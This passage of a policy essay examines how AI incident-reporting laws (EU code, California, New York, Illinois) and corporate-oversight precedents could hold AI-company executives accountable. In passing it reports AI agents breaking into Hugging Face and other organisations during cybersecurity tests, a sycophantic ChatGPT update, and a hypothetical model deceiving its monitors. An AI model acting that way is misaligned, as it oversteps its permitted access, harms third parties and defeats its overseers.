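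The chapter also requires the management body to oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge". As signs of a healthy culture, it suggests anonymous surveys that show staff are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use. A board could ask for both without understanding how a model works. No measure in the chapter sets a deadline for telling the board about a serious incident.

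The deadlines for telling regulators are much tighter:

| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, or considers it reasonably likely. If the break-in at Hugging Face fell under these rules, OpenAI's five days would have started by 20 July, when it linked the break-in to its model, and ended by 25 July. Whether they started earlier would depend on what its staff had suspected before then.

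A company must update its first report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must explain the causes, including any safeguards that failed, and describe connected patterns such as near misses. The drafters recognised that such evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI lost some of this evidence when it accidentally erased the agents' message board. A developer that kept proper records of near misses could also show them to its directors, but would still have to decide to do so.

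### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after legislators brought it closer to California's law. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the Act requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, but does not protect whistleblowers. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

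An earlier version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would have required a developer to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The final version doesn't include this in its list of what a framework must contain. Instead, a large developer must give the state the names of three contacts who will receive the state's inquiries. The text doesn't specify their rank, so a company could name junior lawyers, and the state wouldn't learn from those names which executive had accepted a risk.

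RAISE is stronger than California's law on when the reporting period begins. Its 72 hours start when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. California's 15 days start on "discovering" the incident. Suppose engineers have logs that plainly show a model deceiving its monitors in a dangerous way, but nobody recognises what they mean. New York could argue that the deadline was already running, while under California's law the company could argue that it had not yet discovered the incident. The New York wording gives executives more reason to make sure that someone competent reads the logs.

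Illinois became the third state to pass such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a 72-hour deadline for reports, which go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes confidential reporting channels and protection for employees who raise concerns.

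The Illinois law's main innovation is a compulsory annual audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states. The audit requirement does not take effect until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit covers whether the company complies with the law and does not test any executive's knowledge. But it could give directors an account of the company's safety practices that management did not write.

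President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A company that carried it out would have most of the structure in the European code. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

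| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it means for senior people |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Officers and directors must receive staff reports at least quarterly |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but the underlying law is enforceable | Board committee and executives have defined responsibilities |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The company must name three contacts of any rank |
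| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Directors can learn from an independent audit |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies have agreed to a board committee and an external auditor |

Federal law could still override the state laws. SB 53 expressly does not apply where this happens, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order that threatened lawsuits against states with "onerous" AI laws.

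### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what duties their directors owe the company. (xAI was founded in Nevada.) One of these, the duty of oversight, comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigators accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. He called a claim for breach of this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and he approved a settlement in which Caremark's directors paid nothing.

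Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A shareholder who sues must prove that:

- the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it or its warnings;
- they acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were failing in their duty;
- the failure harmed the company.

Most of these claims fail before anyone testifies. The right to sue belongs to the company, so a shareholder must normally ask the board to bring the case or show that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. The shareholder must also give specific facts suggesting bad faith without having seen the company's internal messages. Shareholders can ask to inspect company records first, but since 2025 Delaware has largely limited these requests to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which are unlikely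 to include an engineer's warning that never reached the board.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream company, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received repeated warnings, but according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food, so following food regulations and discussing general operations with the board was not enough. The case settled for $60 million.

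A judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety and no regular way to hear employees' safety complaints, and that it had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. This case also settled, for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid, and the money went to the company rather than the victims, as it does in all such cases.

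In 2023 a judge extended the duty to officers in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. He held that the company's former head of human resources had to watch for serious problems in his own area and report them upwards. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's head of security would have to pass on serious security warnings. The claimant would still have to prove bad faith, and misjudging an alert would not be enough. The judge later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings they received.

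A shareholder could argue that model safety is as important to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. But OpenAI has a board committee for safety and security, written procedures for incidents and an advisory group, so its directors have clearly tried to set up a system to oversee safety. To win a case over Hugging Face, a shareholder would have to show that the directors received warnings and deliberately ignored them. No public evidence currently shows either, so the claim would probably fail on what is known now.

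An earlier case about hacking supports the same conclusion. In 2022 a judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company through which Russian hackers had reached its customers. According to the complaint, the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The judge considered the reporting to the board poor but saw no bad faith, because committees were responsible for the subject and the directors had not ignored a clear warning. He also noted that the company was not accused of breaking cybersecurity law. Laws such as SB 53 may make claims against directors of AI companies somewhat easier, because they impose specific duties that directors could be accused of neglecting.

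The duty therefore works best against a board with no system. Once a system exists, a director who receives a warning and does too little faces more legal risk than one who never receives it. This gives directors a reason to create a safety committee but little reason to check whether bad news reaches it.

### Executives who certify their controls

American law deals with this problem more directly in financial reporting. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign a certification with every annual and quarterly report that, as far as they know, the report contains no materially false statement. They must also certify that they have designed controls to ensure that important information reaches them, have recently evaluated those controls,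 and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

So executives have to vouch for the quality of their own information as well as for the accounts. A separate section makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it does not meet the Act's requirements, and an executive who does so wilfully faces up to 20 years in prison.

The evidence that the Act changed behaviour is mixed. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in a 2008 study that companies increasingly manipulated their profits through accounting estimates until 2002, and did so much less afterwards. But companies then began to manipulate profits more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending just before the end of the year, which auditors find harder to challenge. The study can't isolate the effect of certification, because it compared periods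 before and after the whole Act, and regulators, auditors and investors were all paying more attention to fraud at the time.

An order in summer 2002 required the heads of large companies to swear that their companies' accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya and two colleagues found no detectable effect on share prices, which suggests that investors learned little from the signatures. Beverly Hirtle, however, found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their chief executives certified. Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to assess, so investors may have valued a personal promise more. If that explanation is right, it is mildly encouraging for AI, where outsiders also find it hard to assess what companies tell them.

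A later study by Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) is less encouraging about whether companies admit their weaknesses. Among companies that had to correct their accounts because of faulty controls, it found that only a minority had reported those faults beforehand, although a related section of the Act required them to assess their controls every year. Some managers may have hidden the faults, and others may not have looked hard enough to find them.

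The first major criminal test of certification was the trial of Richard Scrushy, the founder and chief executive of HealthSouth, a hospital company. HealthSouth had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty. Scrushy had certified some of the accounts, but his lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him. A jury acquitted him of all charges in 2005, which shows that an executive who has signed a certificate can still claim ignorance. Four years later, a judge in a civil case found him responsible and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion. The outcomes differed partly because the standard of proof is lower in a civil case.

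### Approving people for their jobs

Britain chose to regulate individuals after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior bankers had shown "poor, perhaps deliberately poor, understanding of the front line". It found responsibility was shared so widely that regulators could seldom hold one person to account.

The Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016 for banks and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators must approve people before they take the most senior jobs, and consider their honesty, competence and financial soundness. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If a firm breaks the rules in an area, regulators can penalise the responsible manager for not taking the steps a reasonable person in that job would have taken. The regulators have to prove this failure. Parliament originally planned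 to make managers prove their innocence, but never brought that rule into force.

In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. A regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 in 2023 because he had not done enough to check that a supplier was ready. Under this kind of rule, unlike a rule about knowledge, he could be fined even if he did not know that the supplier would fail. AI developers that relied on a contractor to isolate their cybersecurity tests made a similar mistake, but no regulator can ask which of their executives should have checked.

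In another case, Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried in 2016 to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague he had hired. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and he kept his job for another three years. The fine showed that a chief executive could be punished for pursuing a whistleblower, but staff may have concluded from his staying on that the consequences were minor.

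In a December 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. But firms had a reason to please their own regulator, and the survey did not compare them with similar firms outside the regime. There have been few fines, which could mean either that managers behave better or that cases are hard to prove. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed simplifying the regime, partly because approvals took too long and firms found the paperwork burdensome.

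### A similar rule for AI developers

An AI version of section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would require a chief executive to certify every quarter that the company has a working system for telling her about serious failures. She would have to describe how she had tested the system, list the serious incidents that reached her late and report any weaknesses to the board. A chief executive who learns of most incidents from newspapers would find it hard to sign this certification. The law would not require a promise that the models are safe, which nobody can honestly make.

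A badly written rule could encourage her not to ask. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious fault. If he asks, he will find any fault and delay the launch, which will cost him $1 million in pay. If he doesn't ask, there is a 50% chance that a fault will become public. His expected costs depend on the law:

| Rule | Cost of asking | Cost of not asking |
|---|---|---|
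| He pays a penalty only for faults he knew about | $200,000 | $0 |
| He pays $1 million if he did not take reasonable steps | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| He pays $5 million if he did not take reasonable steps | $200,000 | $500,000 |

On these invented figures, a selfish executive would ask only if the law required him to take reasonable steps, the penalty were above $2 million, and he had to pay it himself. British financial regulators forbid firms to pay their managers' fines, whereas insurers paid for Boeing's directors. A decent executive would ask anyway, but the law shouldn't make him lose money by doing so.

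American criminal law already limits the use of deliberate ignorance as a defense. Under a 2011 Supreme Court decision, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a person counts as knowing a fact if they believe it is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. That would cover a chief executive who told staff never to put bad test results in writing, but not one who was busy and never thought to ask.

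A more ordinary danger is that certification produces only paperwork. Executives who certify accounts often ask their subordinates to sign certificates too, so the chief executive of an AI company might soon have 40 signed statements that there was nothing to report, and all of them could be sincere. Managers at Anthropic could honestly have signed such a statement in May 2026, when nobody there knew that its models had broken into other organisations. Certification would have helped only if the fear of signing had led someone to search the logs.

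A rule that punished any missed warning might also lead staff to protect themselves by reporting everything. OpenAI and Anthropic have tens of thousands of incidents under review, so trivial reports could flood executives. The rule would need a definition of a serious incident that regulators could revise as models changed. The definition should also cover failures well below SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties, since the sycophantic ChatGPT update and the Hugging Face break-in both fell below it.

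A fitness test is harder to justify. Regulators can check a banker's record against decades of experience with failed banks, but there is little agreement about what the head of an AI company must know, and few officials could judge the answers. Formal qualifications would be a poor substitute, because trained researchers have also missed failures in their own companies. In the United States, a power to approve chief executives could also let a president reward friends and punish critics. A more modest law could require executives to explain a few failure modes to an independent engineer, without letting the government decide who gets the job.

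The British statement of responsibilities would be cheaper and probably more useful. The public still doesn't know who approved the restart of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests on 7 July. If the company had already filed a statement naming the executive responsible for restarting tests after a security incident, investigators would know whom to question. That executive would also have had good reason to ask, on 6 July, what the agents had been doing.
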